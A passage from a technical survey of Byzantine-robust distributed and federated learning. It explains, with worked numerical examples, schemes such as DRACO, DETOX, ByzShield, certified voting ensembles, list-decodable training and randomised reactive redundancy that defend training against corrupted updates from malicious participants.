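Malkani separates two kinds of loss that most benchmarks combine. When a hospital turns malicious, its attack harms the model, but the model also loses the hospital's honest data, which no aggregation rule can replace. To measure the second loss, Malkani repeated each run without the hospital. In the skin dataset, the largest of six centres held 53.4% of the training images. When it attacked, rules that treated every centre equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points through the missing data and only 2.3 to 3.8 through the attack. In the heart dataset, the missing data accounted for a loss of 15.0 to 19.1 points, while the attack changed accuracy by no more than 2.6. Much of the loss that appears to be a failure of the defence therefore comes from losing a large contributor's data.

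Rules that weighted each centre by the size of its dataset gave very different results. If one centre has more than 50% of the weight, a weighted median always returns that centre's values, so the other five have no influence even when everyone is honest. When the large centre attacked, the rules that depended on these weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack itself. One attacker among six is well within the usual limit on f, but the limit must also apply to the attackers' share of the weight.

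All of this assumes the server knows f, which it usually has to guess. If the guess f̂ is too low, the trimmed mean fails badly, because the extreme values it doesn't trim go into the average. Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, four of whom sent random noise. When the clients' data were similar, accuracy was 75.8% with f̂ = 4 and 25.7% with f̂ = 3.

Overestimating the number of attackers is safer than underestimating it, but it can reduce accuracy. The best possible coefficient is f̂/(n−f−f̂), which grows with f̂ even if there are no attackers. In runs where everyone was honest, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 77.9% when participants' data were similar, and from 65.6% to 43.4% when they were very different. The rules' output doesn't show how many participants attacked, so it can't help the server choose f̂.

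## DRACO: recovering the exact result by repeating the work

The error that Krum allows is proportional to the variance of the honest updates, so it would disappear if all honest participants sent the same update. A server in a datacentre can arrange this by giving several workers the same data. DRACO, which researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison introduced in 2018, uses this repetition to recover the exact sum of the gradients in every round. It needs no assumption about how much the gradients vary, and it works even if the attackers know the data, the defence and one another's plans, but at least 2f+1 workers must compute every gradient.

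### Assignment, encoding and decoding

In ordinary distributed training, the server splits a batch of data into n pieces, each worker computes the gradient for one piece, and the server adds up the gradients. *DRACO* uses an assignment table to give each piece to several workers. Each worker uses an encoding function to combine its gradients into a single update, so it sends no more numbers than in ordinary training. The server then uses a decoding function to recover the sum of the n pieces' gradients from the n updates, even if f of the updates are corrupted.

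The simplest version is the repetition code. The server divides the workers into groups of 2f+1 and gives everyone in a group the same pieces. Each worker adds up its gradients and sends the total. The server takes the majority value in each group and adds these values together.

With nine workers and f = 1, there are three groups of three, and each worker processes three pieces instead of one. Suppose the correct totals for the groups are 12, 9 and 15, and an attacker in the second group sends −66. The server receives 9, 9 and −66 from that group, keeps the majority value, 9, and gets the correct sum of 36. In general, even if all f attackers are in the same group, they cannot outvote its f+1 honest workers.

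The computation needed for voting grows in proportion to n, whereas Krum compares every pair of updates. The server goes through a group's replies once, keeping one candidate and a counter. A reply that matches the candidate raises the counter by one, and any other reply lowers it by one. When the counter is at zero, the next reply becomes the new candidate. If some value has a majority, it is the candidate at the end.

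### Why 2f copies are not enough

Suppose only 2f workers compute a certain gradient, and split them into two equal teams, A and B. In one situation, the gradient is 1 and team B is malicious, sending exactly what it would have sent if the gradient were −1. In the other, the gradient is −1 and team A is malicious, sending what it would have sent if the gradient were 1.

The server receives the same updates in both situations. Team A's updates fit a gradient of 1, team B's fit a gradient of −1, and the remaining workers' updates don't depend on this piece because they never processed it. The server must therefore give the same answer both times, but the correct sums differ by 2, so it is wrong in at least one situation. With fewer than 2f copies, the attack is even easier. Every piece therefore needs at least 2f+1 copies, which means f must be less than half of n.

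The argument holds for every possible encoding and decoding function, so no code can work with less replication. This is consistent with Hamming's code, which protects four binary digits by adding only three, because each of those four digits affects at least three of the seven digits sent. A good code reduces the number of digits sent, but replication is the number of workers that need each gradient, and each of them has to compute it.

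The bound assumes that the server decides from the workers' replies alone. If the server can investigate when replies disagree, f+1 copies are enough to start with.

### The cyclic code

DRACO's second code arranges the pieces in a circle and gives each worker 2f+1 consecutive pieces, starting from a different point. No two workers have the same set, so their honest updates differ and the server can't take a vote. Instead, the encoding makes honest updates satisfy equations that a false update would break.

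A case with four workers and f = 1 shows the principle, using whole numbers where DRACO uses complex ones. Each worker computes three of the four gradients, with worker j skipping gradient gⱼ. It then sends

zⱼ = (j−1)g₁ + (j−2)g₂ + (j−3)g₃ + (j−4)g₄.

Worker j doesn't need the gradient it skipped, because that gradient has a weight of zero. Collecting the terms gives zⱼ = jS − T, where S is the sum of the gradients and T is g₁ + 2g₂ + 3g₃ + 4g₄. The four honest updates, plotted against the workers' numbers, therefore lie on a straight line with slope S.

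Suppose the gradients are 3, 4, 4 and 5, which sum to 16. The honest updates are −27, −11, 5 and 21, which rise by 16 from each worker to the next. If worker 3 sends 20 instead of 5, the server could compute a slope from each of the six pairs of workers. The three pairs without worker 3 give 16, while the other three give 23.5, 31 and 1.

Trying every subset quickly becomes impractical. With 45 workers and f = 5, it takes 35 updates to determine the sum, and there are about 3.2 billion ways to choose them. The decoder therefore locates the corrupted updates first. When the values lie on a straight line, z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃ and z₂ − 2z₃ + z₄ are both zero. In this example they are 15 and −30. An error of e by worker 3 produces e and −2e, and no other worker's error produces values in that ratio, so worker 3's number must be 15 too high. This works much like Hamming's parity checks, whose results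 give the position of a wrong digit.

The full decoder has four steps.

1. The server multiplies the parameters of every update by the same random weights and adds them up, which reduces each update to one number. A corrupted update still shows an error unless the random weights happen to cancel it exactly, which has probability zero.
2. It computes 2f check values, all of which are zero if nobody lied.
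3. It solves f equations to find the pattern behind the check values, and uses a Fourier transform to turn this into one number per worker. The number is zero for a correct update and non-zero for a corrupted one.
4. It discards the corrupted updates and solves for the weights with which the others add up to the correct sum.

### Identification and convergence

Both codes identify attackers as a by-product of recovering the sum. With the repetition code, any worker whose update differs from its group's majority has sent a corrupted one. With the cyclic code, the server must identify the attackers before it can compute the sum. Being identified by either code is evidence of a fault, unlike being excluded by Krum, because an honest worker never deviates from the correct value. A malicious worker who sends the correct value is not identified, but does no harm in that round.

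These accusations are reliable only if the limit on f holds, since colluders who form a majority in a group can frame an honest worker.

Since every round produces the correct sum, the parameters after each round, including the last, are the same as they would have been without attackers. Any proof that ordinary training converges therefore applies unchanged. Proofs for median-based rules often require restrictive assumptions, such as convex losses, and each training algorithm needs its own proof. DRACO works with any algorithm that needs only sums of gradients, even if the losses aren't convex.

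### The tests of 2018

*DRACO* reports tests on Amazon's cloud with 45 workers, of which 1, 3 or 5 were malicious. The attackers, drawn at random in every round, either sent their gradient multiplied by −100 or set every parameter of the update to −100. The tests compared the method with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

DRACO reached a given accuracy 1.9 times as fast on MNIST and up to 19 times as fast on a set of movie reviews. On CIFAR-10, DRACO reached 90% accuracy under the reversed gradients, while the geometric median never did.

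The table breaks down the time per round, in seconds, for ResNet-152, a large image classifier for its day, when five workers sent the constant update.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding | Decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 0 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, repetition code | 20.8 | 39.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 68.2 |
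| DRACO, cyclic code | 23.1 | 39.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 75.0 |

With f = 5, each gradient needs eleven copies, and computing took about thirteen times as long as in plain training. The whole round took only 2.3 times as long, because sending the updates took most of the time. On a faster network, the slowdown would be closer to the increase in computing time. The tests also did not include rules that need less computation than the geometric median, such as the coordinate-wise median, so DRACO's advantage over the geometric median is little evidence that it would beat them.

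Replication becomes a serious problem when f grows with the size of the cluster. If a tenth of the workers may be malicious, a hundred workers must do every computation 21 times, so together they do the useful work of about 4.8 workers. A thousand workers must do every computation 201 times and do the useful work of about five, because nearly all the extra machines are used for checking.

### What the copies require

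DRACO requires a server that can give the same data to many workers. *DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019), a successor to DRACO by largely the same team, assumes that the server owns the data and acknowledges that this rules out federated learning for now. Repeating the work also can't reveal mislabelled data, just as rerunning a client's program can't.

Majority voting also requires honest results to match bit for bit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two honest machines that split up a calculation differently may therefore return slightly different gradients, and a server that looks for identical values may find no majority. The workers must also make the same random choices, such as how to crop or flip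 training images.

In *ByzShield*, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) ensured that honest workers in their experiments returned identical gradients. Where this isn't possible, they suggest grouping nearly equal replies into clusters and using the largest cluster. But attackers can then shift the result slightly while staying within that cluster, so recovery is only approximate. If the tolerance is too narrow, the server will flag honest workers as attackers because of rounding differences. The cyclic code has a similar problem, since rounding prevents its check values from being exactly zero.

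### DETOX: small groups and a second filter

DETOX reduces the replication by accepting that attackers will win some votes. It has three steps.

1. The server randomly divides the workers into small groups of r, where r is odd. Everyone in a group computes the same gradient, and the server takes the majority value, or zero if there is none.
2. It divides the winning values into larger sets and averages each set.
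3. It applies a robust rule, such as the median, to these averages.

Rajput and colleagues ran experiments with 45 workers, five of them malicious, in groups of three. If the workers are divided at random, an average of 0.43 of the 15 groups have at least two attackers. Voting thus reduces the expected share of corrupted values from 11% to about 3%, and the chance that no group has an attacking majority is 60%. DRACO would need eleven copies to guarantee that no group has an attacking majority.

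In theory, the saving grows with f. If at most one worker in 80 is malicious and r is at least 3 + 2 log₂ f, attackers win at most one vote on average. For f = 16, that means eleven copies instead of DRACO's 33. The experiments had a much larger share of attackers than the theorem covers, but the method still raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under "A Little Is Enough", from 43.7% to 86.2% when combined with the median and from 45.2% to 80.3% with MultiKrum. It also made rounds up to three times as fast, because the server aggregated 15 values instead of 45.

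All of this depends on the attackers being assigned to groups at random. DETOX keeps the same groups throughout training, so an attacker who learns the assignment and can choose which machines to take over will choose two from the same group of three. DRACO doesn't have this weakness as long as there are at most f attackers, because they can't form a majority in any group.

### ByzShield: spreading the overlaps

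ByzShield is designed for attackers who know which workers are assigned which pieces of work. Its main idea is to give any two workers little work in common, so that colluders rarely work on the same piece.

In one version, 15 workers process 25 pieces, with each piece going to three workers. The server arranges the pieces in a 5 × 5 grid and assigns them using three Latin squares. Each square fills the grid with five symbols so that every symbol appears once in each row and column. Each symbol in a square corresponds to a different worker, which processes the five pieces in that symbol's cells. The squares are chosen so that any symbol from one shares exactly one cell with any symbol from another. Two workers from the same square therefore share no pieces, and two from different squares share exactly one.

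The server takes the majority value for each piece and then the coordinate-wise median of the 25 results. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tried every choice of attackers to find the largest share of gradients that the attackers could corrupt before the server took the median. The table gives this share in percent. "Groups of three" is the assignment that DETOX uses. Without repetition, each worker computes its own gradient.

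| Malicious workers out of 15 | No repetition | Groups of three | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 27 | 40 | 20 |
| 5 | 33 | 40 | 32 |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 48 |
| 7 | 47 | 60 | 56 |

Groups of three triple the work, but against well-chosen attackers they never do better than no repetition and usually do worse. ByzShield helps considerably when there are few attackers, but it barely helps against five and does harm against six. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and five copies of each computation, nine well-placed attackers controlled three of DETOX's five groups. They kept its accuracy at 10%, no better than guessing, even with the crude reversed-gradient attack.

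When attackers can win the vote on a piece, a worker whose reply is in the minority may be honest. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) therefore uses each worker's disagreements across several pieces to identify attackers. In one of its assignments, seven workers process seven pieces, with three workers on each, and every pair of workers shares exactly one piece. An honest worker can disagree only with attackers, so any worker who disagrees with more than f others must be malicious.

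Suppose f = 2 and two attackers lie only about the piece they share. They outvote the third worker assigned to it, and at first each attacker has disagreed with only one worker. But the server reshuffles the assignment between rounds, so the third worker can change. Once the pair has outvoted three different honest workers, each attacker has three disagreements, one more than an honest worker could have.

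### Exact recovery with private data

Clients with private data can't copy one another's work, but their data may already contain enough redundancy to recover the exact result. *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) gives the condition, called 2f-redundancy. It requires that any n−2f honest participants have the same best models as all the honest participants together. When the losses are convex and differentiable, this condition is necessary and sufficient for exact recovery. Liu and colleagues later extended it to approximate recovery.

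Suppose four hospitals, at most one of them malicious, want to fit a line y = a + bx relating a drug's dose x to the patient's response y. Here n−2f = 2. Each hospital has one measurement, and the honest measurements are (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 7) and (4, 9), which all lie on y = 1 + 2x. It takes two of these measurements to find the line, and any two will do, so the condition holds although all four hospitals have different data. If the third hospital reports (3, 10), the other three points still lie on one line, but no line passes through the false point and two of the others. The server can therefore recover the line exactly and identify the hospital that sent the false report. The cyclic code worked the same way, except that the server created the straight line by its choice of weights.

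Now suppose the measurements contain some noise, and the hospitals report (1, 3), (2, 5.2), (3, 6.9) and (4, 9). Each pair gives a different line, with slopes from 1.7 to 2.2, so the condition fails. The best slope for the honest hospitals is between 1.90 and 1.99, depending on which hospital is lying, if any, so the server can get close to the honest answer but can't recover it exactly.

The proof that the condition is necessary resembles the one about 2f copies. Suppose a model is best for n−2f honest participants but not for the other f. The f attackers can pretend that it is also best for their own data. The server then sees n−f participants for whom the model appears to be best and f for whom it does not. The model is the right answer if those f are the attackers and the wrong one if they are honest, and the server cannot distinguish the two cases.

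When the condition holds, the server can look for a group of n−f participants in which one model is best for every subgroup of n−2f. At least one such subgroup is entirely honest, so its best model is also the best for all honest participants. This procedure is mainly of theoretical interest, because with 100 participants and ten attackers the server has about 17 trillion groups to consider. Each participant also has to send a complete description of its loss, which may reveal its data. Gupta and Vaidya point to a more practical method based on gradient descent, which needs further assumptions about the losses.

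*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) argues that real data meet the condition naturally in many applications, while *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) calls it hard to fulfil. Even when all the data come from one distribution, the condition is certain to hold only for losses averaged over that whole distribution. Hospitals have finite samples, so their data usually resemble the noisy example, even if their patients are alike.

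Making the model large enough to fit everyone's data perfectly doesn't solve the problem either, because many parameter settings would fit the data of n−2f participants perfectly but fail on the rest.

For data without this redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya offer a weaker guarantee. The server fits a model to every group of n−f participants and keeps the one with the lowest total loss. If losses are never negative, this model's total loss on some set of all but at most f honest participants is no higher than the lowest total loss achievable on all the honest participants. The guarantee does not limit the model's loss on the honest participants left out of that set, who may be the hospitals with the most unusual patients.

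## Ensembles and lists of models: guaranteeing predictions instead of updates

Hospitals with different patients train different models, but those models usually give the same diagnosis for the same scan. A server can therefore compare diagnoses even when comparing updates would reveal little. This makes an exact guarantee possible for private data without 2f-redundancy, if the guarantee covers the model's predictions and not its parameters.

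In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) introduced the first federated method that guarantees predictions. They point out that rules like Krum limit how far attackers can move the parameters, but do not ensure that any particular prediction stays the same. Their method trains many models on different subsets of clients and lets the models vote on each input. LiD-FL tolerates even a malicious majority, but it returns a list of models and guarantees only that at least one is good.

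### Counting votes

The voting guarantee is easiest to derive for the version in *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The server assigns each client to one group by hashing its user ID, that is, turning the ID into a group number with a fixed but random-looking calculation. Each group trains its own model by ordinary federated learning. To classify an input, the server runs every model and takes the most common label.

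Suppose 100 honest clients are split into 20 groups, and each group trains its own model. Given an image of a handwritten 4, 14 models classify it as a 4, five as a 9 and one as a 7. If some of the clients had been malicious, each could have changed at most one vote, because each belongs to only one group. The most harmful change turns a vote for 4 into a vote for 9, which cuts the lead by two. Four malicious clients could leave ten votes for 4 and nine for 9, so the prediction would still be 4. Five could change the prediction to 9. The prediction is therefore safe against any four malicious clients, whatever they send.

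In general, if the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the number of malicious clients that cannot change the prediction is

f* = ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not. FLCert settles ties in favour of the label with the lower number.

A group without malicious clients must train exactly the same model whatever happens in the other groups, so the server fixes the random choices made in training. Each group can use any aggregation rule. With plain averaging, one malicious client controls its group's model completely, but the group still has only one vote.

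The same count can be applied to votes that may already have been manipulated. If the vote is 14 to 5 and at most four clients are malicious, the label would have been the same had those clients been honest. The server therefore recovers the label exactly, but it does not recover the model or detect an attack. A dissenting vote is not evidence of an attack, since six models in the example disagreed with the majority even though every client was honest.

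### Certified accuracy

The guarantee protects whatever label the honest clients' models would have chosen, even a wrong one. Certified accuracy for a given f therefore counts only the share of test inputs that the ensemble labels correctly and for which f* is at least f. No attack by f clients can reduce accuracy on that test set below this figure. Researchers measure it by training with honest clients only and counting the votes.

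The 2021 method draws its subsets at random, so a client can belong to several. If there are n clients and each subset has k of them, f malicious clients appear in a fraction 1 − C(n−f, k)/C(n, k) of all subsets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients out of n. The winner's lead, as a share of the votes, must be more than twice that fraction. With 1,000 clients, subsets of ten and 20 malicious clients, about 18% of the subsets contain a malicious client, so the lead must exceed about 37 percentage points.

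There are about 2.6 × 10²³ such subsets. Cao, Jia and Gong trained models on 500 of them and estimated how the rest would vote, with at most a 0.1% chance that any certificate for the test set was wrong. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients out of 1,000. It fell to zero at 61, because 500 models are then too few to certify even a unanimous vote. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero with even one malicious client.

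Disjoint groups do not require such an estimate. Cao and colleagues divided 1,000 clients into 500 groups of about two each and certified 81% accuracy on MNIST with 100 malicious clients. Certified accuracy was 74% when the clients' data were less alike.

### The price of small groups

Even a unanimous vote is safe only if the number of attackers is at most half the number of groups. Tolerating more attackers requires more groups, which leaves each group with less data. On all five datasets in *FLCert*, a single model was more accurate than the ensemble when there was no attack.

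Clients need not do more work than they would to train a single model. In one comparison, each client trained for 100 rounds within its group, which is as much work as taking part in a tenth of the 1,000 rounds needed for a single model. This gave 73% certified accuracy, compared with 74% after longer training. However, the server has to store 500 models and run them all for every prediction.

Small groups do worst when clients have very different data. If each client has pictures of only two of the ten digits, a random group of five may have no picture of a 7, and its model will misclassify every 7. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) therefore form groups of dissimilar clients. Every client first trains briefly and sends an update. The server sorts the clients into types by the similarity of these updates, then puts one client of each type in every group.

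In a test on MNIST with 100 clients holding 50 images each, mixed groups kept certified accuracy above 80% with up to five malicious clients and above 60% with up to nine. For random groups, the limits were two and three malicious clients, respectively. Grouping similar clients together gave only 27% accuracy even without attackers, because no model had learned to tell all the digits apart.

However, the mixing gives attackers a new way to interfere. They cannot change their hashed IDs, but they can fake the update that the server uses for sorting. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can influence their own placement this way, and the certificate covers any placement of the attackers. But a fake update might also change how the server sorts the honest clients. One attacker could then alter the membership of several groups, and so several votes, which the certificate does not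 cover.

### Certificates for actions, labels and triggers

Voting also works for agents that learn to act by trial and error, as Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) show in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, the formula for f* applies unchanged. If the action is a quantity, such as a force, the method takes the geometric median of the actions that the K groups' models propose. As long as f is less than K/2, attackers can move the result by at most

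2w(K − f)/(K − 2f),

where w is the largest distance between any group's proposal and the combined action before the attack. With five groups, that is 2.7w for one attacker and 6w for two. This is only approximate recovery, and the error again depends on how much honest participants differ.

The experiments tested conditions well outside the theorem's guarantee, with nine malicious agents out of 30 and only five groups. The ensemble withstood the attacks when each group used a robust aggregation rule, but not when the groups used plain averaging. Much of the protection must therefore have come from the aggregation rules within the groups rather than from the vote.

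Two papers from 2026 improve certificates for a single owner who splits a dataset among several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one false label is enough to flip a model's vote. It uses knowledge of how each model works to determine when flipping a vote would take more false labels, so it can certify more predictions. The improvement doesn't apply to malicious clients who can send any update, since they don't need to falsify labels.

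*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) deals with attackers who alter both the training data and the input. FLCert guarantees the label of one exact input, so its guarantee for a photo of a green car does not cover the same photo with a small sticker that triggers a backdoor. The newer method covers both kinds of change with one certificate by combining the vote with random noise at prediction time. Its tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10.

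### Why a malicious majority rules out a single answer

All of these votes fail if attackers control most of the groups, just as Krum fails when f reaches n/2. An attacker who can register enough fake accounts may well outnumber the honest clients.

Suppose nine clients each report the best value for a model's only parameter. Three report 0, three report 50 and three report 100. The server knows only that at least three clients are honest. Any of the three groups could be the honest one, with the other six clients inventing their data. If the server answers 50, it may be wrong by 50, and the attackers could have made that error as large as they liked. No amount of computing power helps, because the reports don't show which group is honest. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) states the general result that no method can reliably estimate an average with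 a single answer when less than half the data is clean.

The server could still return all three values with a guarantee that one is right. Coding theorists have used this idea, called list decoding, since the 1950s for messages with too many errors to correct. The server that received 4 and 7 from two workers could likewise have returned both values. If a share γ of the clients is honest, there may be up to 1/γ groups of that size that are equally likely to be the honest one, so the list needs about 1/γ entries. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) makes this point about clusters of data, each of which has an equally valid average.

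Trusted data can let the server choose among candidate models. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies both lists and the semi-verified model, in which the server also has a few data points known to be genuine. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) gives the server its own trustworthy dataset. The method then needs only one honest client, does not need to know f, and has a bound on the remaining error.

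### How LiD-FL keeps a good model on its list

*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) is for servers without trusted data. The server keeps a list of q models and repeats five steps.

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains that model on its own data and returns an update. A malicious client may return anything.
3. The server applies the update to a copy of the model and adds the result to the list, which now has q+1 models.
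4. Every client votes for one model. Honest clients choose the one with the lowest loss on data they have set aside.
5. The server removes the model with the fewest votes.

The vote protects the best model even if most voters are malicious. Suppose 14 of 35 clients are honest and the server keeps two models, so that three compete in each vote. If all 14 vote for the best one, the 21 attackers can push it into last place only by giving each of the other two more than 14 votes, and they don't have enough. In general, a model can't come last if it has more than n/(q+1) votes, so a list of ⌊1/γ⌋ models is long enough. If honest clients split their votes between two equally good models, at least one survives, because the server removes only one.

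As with exclusion by MultiKrum, coming last is no evidence of malice, so LiD-FL does not detect attacks or identify attackers.

With the shortest permissible list, which has two models, the attackers can vote out the best model if three of the 14 honest clients misjudge which one is best. Suppose each honest client errs independently with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least three err is then about 0.03% per round, but about 40% over 1,500 rounds. With three models on the list, six honest clients would have to err in the same round, and the chance of that happening over the whole run is less than one in 200,000.

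Training makes progress when the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens with probability at least γ/q. This probability is the same in every round, so the expected loss keeps shrinking until only an error that grows with q/γ remains. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, that all honest clients' data come from the same distribution, and that the server knows a lower bound on γ. Liu, Shan and colleagues also tested neural networks, but they left to future work a guarantee for these networks and an extension to clients with differing data.

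They tested the method with 35 clients on handwritten characters in 62 classes. The table gives logistic regression's lowest accuracy across six attacks. The last column shows the best result among four other rules, including the plain average and the median.

| Malicious clients | Models on the list | Chance of progress per round | LiD-FL | Best other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 60% | 57% | 24% |
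| 60% | 2 | 20% | 55% | 2% |
| 80% | 5 | 4% | 49% | 1% |

With 80% malicious clients, as few as 60 of LiD-FL's 1,500 rounds may have improved the best model. The method is also wasteful because only one client trains in each round. When 60% of the clients were malicious, plain averaging was more accurate than LiD-FL against simple random noise (62% versus 55%).

### Choosing from the list

The accuracies for LiD-FL are for the best model on the final list, which the experimenters found by testing every model on clean data from all 35 clients. A real server without data can't do this, nor can it hold a vote for a single winner, because the malicious majority would decide the result.

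Liu, Shan and colleagues suggest that each client test the models on its own data and use whichever it prefers. That may suit a hospital with plenty of records, but not a company that wants to sell one model to customers who have no data. It also offers little protection against backdoors, because the guarantee concerns average loss. A model that mislabels only green cars can still have a very low average loss, so an honest client may vote for it.

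With a few trusted data points, the server could choose from the list, but its choice can be no better than the best entry. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms for estimating averages produced only low-accuracy lists, so the final choice was inaccurate too. The paper therefore looks for ways to make the list more accurate.

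## Checking first and investigating later: schemes that halve the repetition

DRACO makes 2f+1 copies of every gradient in every round, even when no worker lies. Since f+1 copies are enough to detect a lie, a server can request f+1 by default and ask for more only when they disagree. Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, call this reactive redundancy. Like DRACO, it requires a trusted server that can give the same data to several workers, and f must be less than half of n.

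### More copies only after a disagreement

Gupta and Vaidya's deterministic scheme has four steps per round.

1. The server gives each data point to f+1 workers, who compute its gradient.
2. The server compares the f+1 copies. If they agree, the value is correct, because at least one of the workers is honest.
3. If they differ, the server gives that data point to f more workers. With 2f+1 copies, the majority value is correct, and any worker who sent something else lied.
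4. The server expels the liars and lowers n and f to match.

This gives exact recovery in every round. It also gives identification without false accusations, as long as there really are at most f attackers.

The expulsions limit the number of investigations. Copies differ only if someone lied, and the majority vote identifies the liar, so every investigation removes at least one attacker. With at most f attackers, there are at most f rounds with investigations, however long training lasts. For f = 5 and 10,000 rounds, at least 9,995 rounds need no more than six copies of each gradient, whereas DRACO needs eleven in every round. Routine checking also needs fewer copies after each expulsion. Once the server has expelled two of the five attackers, four copies are enough.

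Attackers can deny the server this last saving by behaving honestly, so that it still needs f+1 copies until the end. No scheme that relies only on the workers' replies can guarantee the correct result with fewer copies in every round. If only f workers compute a gradient, all of them may be malicious and send the same false value, and the server will see no disagreement.

Under reactive redundancy, the limit of f investigations depends on the attackers being the same machines throughout. A fault that moves from machine to machine could trigger an investigation in every round, and the server would expel one machine after another. DRACO tolerates attackers that change from round to round because it never relies on past rounds.

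### An example with three workers

The f+1 workers need not send separate copies of each gradient. Gupta and Vaidya give an example with n = 3 and f = 1 in which each worker computes two gradients but sends only one combined update. Worker 1 has the first and second data points, worker 2 the second and third, and worker 3 the third and first. They send

c₁ = g₁ + 2g₂,  c₂ = −g₂ + g₃,  c₃ = −g₁ − 2g₃.

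Any two of these updates are enough to compute the sum of the gradients:

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ = c₁ + c₂ = −(c₂ + c₃) = (c₁ − c₃)/2.

Suppose the gradients are 3, 4 and 5, which sum to 12. The honest updates are 11, 1 and −13, and all three formulas give 12. If worker 3 sends −9 instead of −13, the formulas give 12, 8 and 10. The server can tell that a worker sent a false update, but not which one, because the true sum would be 12 if it was worker 3, 8 if it was worker 1 and 10 if it was worker 2.

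To find out, the server gives each data point to the one worker that doesn't yet have it. All three workers can now compute all three gradients, and each sends the updates that the other two should have sent. Workers 1 and 2 both report −13 for worker 3's update, so the server identifies worker 3 as the one that sent a false update and recovers the correct sum, 12. This round took nine gradient computations, as many as if the server had given every data point to all three workers from the start, while a round without a disagreement takes six.

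### Checking at random

Gupta and Vaidya's randomised scheme avoids even the f+1 copies in most rounds. By default, one worker computes each gradient, as in ordinary training. With probability q, the server checks the round by ordering f more copies of every gradient, then another f of any whose copies disagree. It must wait for the workers' updates before deciding whether to check, because a malicious worker who knew that a round would go unchecked would lie in it.

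Gupta and Vaidya define a scheme's efficiency in a round as the number of gradients used in the update divided by the number that workers computed. It is 1 in an unchecked round and at least 1/(2f+1) in a checked one. The expected efficiency is therefore at least

(1 − q) · 1 + q · 1/(2f+1) = 1 − 2fq/(2f+1).

With f = 2 and q = 0.125, the server checks one round in eight and the expected efficiency is at least 90%. The deterministic scheme achieves 33% when no participant sends false results, and DRACO's efficiency is always 20%.

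The 90% figure overstates the scheme's efficiency because it averages the efficiencies of separate rounds. Seven rounds in eight need one copy of each gradient and the eighth needs up to five, so the average is up to 1.5 copies, and as little as two-thirds of the total work contributes to the model. When no worker lies, a checked round needs three copies and the average falls to 1.25. That is still far below the three copies the deterministic scheme needs and the five DRACO needs.

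To find the chance of escaping, suppose a malicious worker corrupts its update in each round with a probability of at least p, independently of other rounds. The server identifies it in any round in which the worker lies and the server checks, which happens with a probability of at least qp. The chance that the worker remains unidentified after t rounds is thus at most

(1 − qp)ᵗ.

With q = 0.125 and p = 0.5, the server has a 1 in 16 chance of catching the worker in each round. The chance of escaping for 100 rounds is 0.9375¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%.

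*SciCheck* (2026) tests a similar calculation on finished training runs. A verifier re-runs k randomly chosen segments of a run that someone else claims to have done. If a share s of the segments is fabricated, the run passes with a probability of at most (1 − s)ᵏ. For k = 10, this limit is 35% when a tenth of the segments are fabricated and 3% when three-tenths are. The measured pass rates were 31–49% and 2–4%. Rates above the limit were mainly due to chance in which segments were drawn. In 21 of the 22 passes that the paper traced, none of the ten draws had landed on a fabricated segment.

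### The corrupted updates that get through

The price of random checking is that some corrupted updates enter the model before the server catches the attacker. If each of f attackers lies with probability p, the probability of a corrupted round before any of them has been identified is

(1 − (1 − p)ᶠ)(1 − q).

In the example with two attackers, that is 0.75 × 0.875, or about 66%.

An attacker who sends corrupted updates less often goes undetected for longer but does not get more of them through. The server has a one in eight chance of checking each corrupted update, so on average seven succeed before it catches one, whether the attacker spreads them over 16 rounds or 800.

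Seven may be enough to corrupt the model, since under plain averaging a single update can move it anywhere. Gupta and Vaidya accept this because they aim for training to converge eventually to a minimum of the loss. If training converges from any starting point, it will also converge from a corrupted model once the attackers have stopped or the server has expelled them. This guarantee is weaker than DRACO's, which covers the parameters after every round.

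The argument works best for convex losses and attacks early in training. A neural network's loss can have many minima, so a corrupted update may send training towards a worse one. An attack in the last round leaves no time for recovery. A worker that lies only in that round has an 87.5% chance of escaping the check, and its update goes straight into the finished model. *SENTINEL* (2026), which concerns a different way of dividing up training, rejects random checks because some attacks do their damage within a few rounds.

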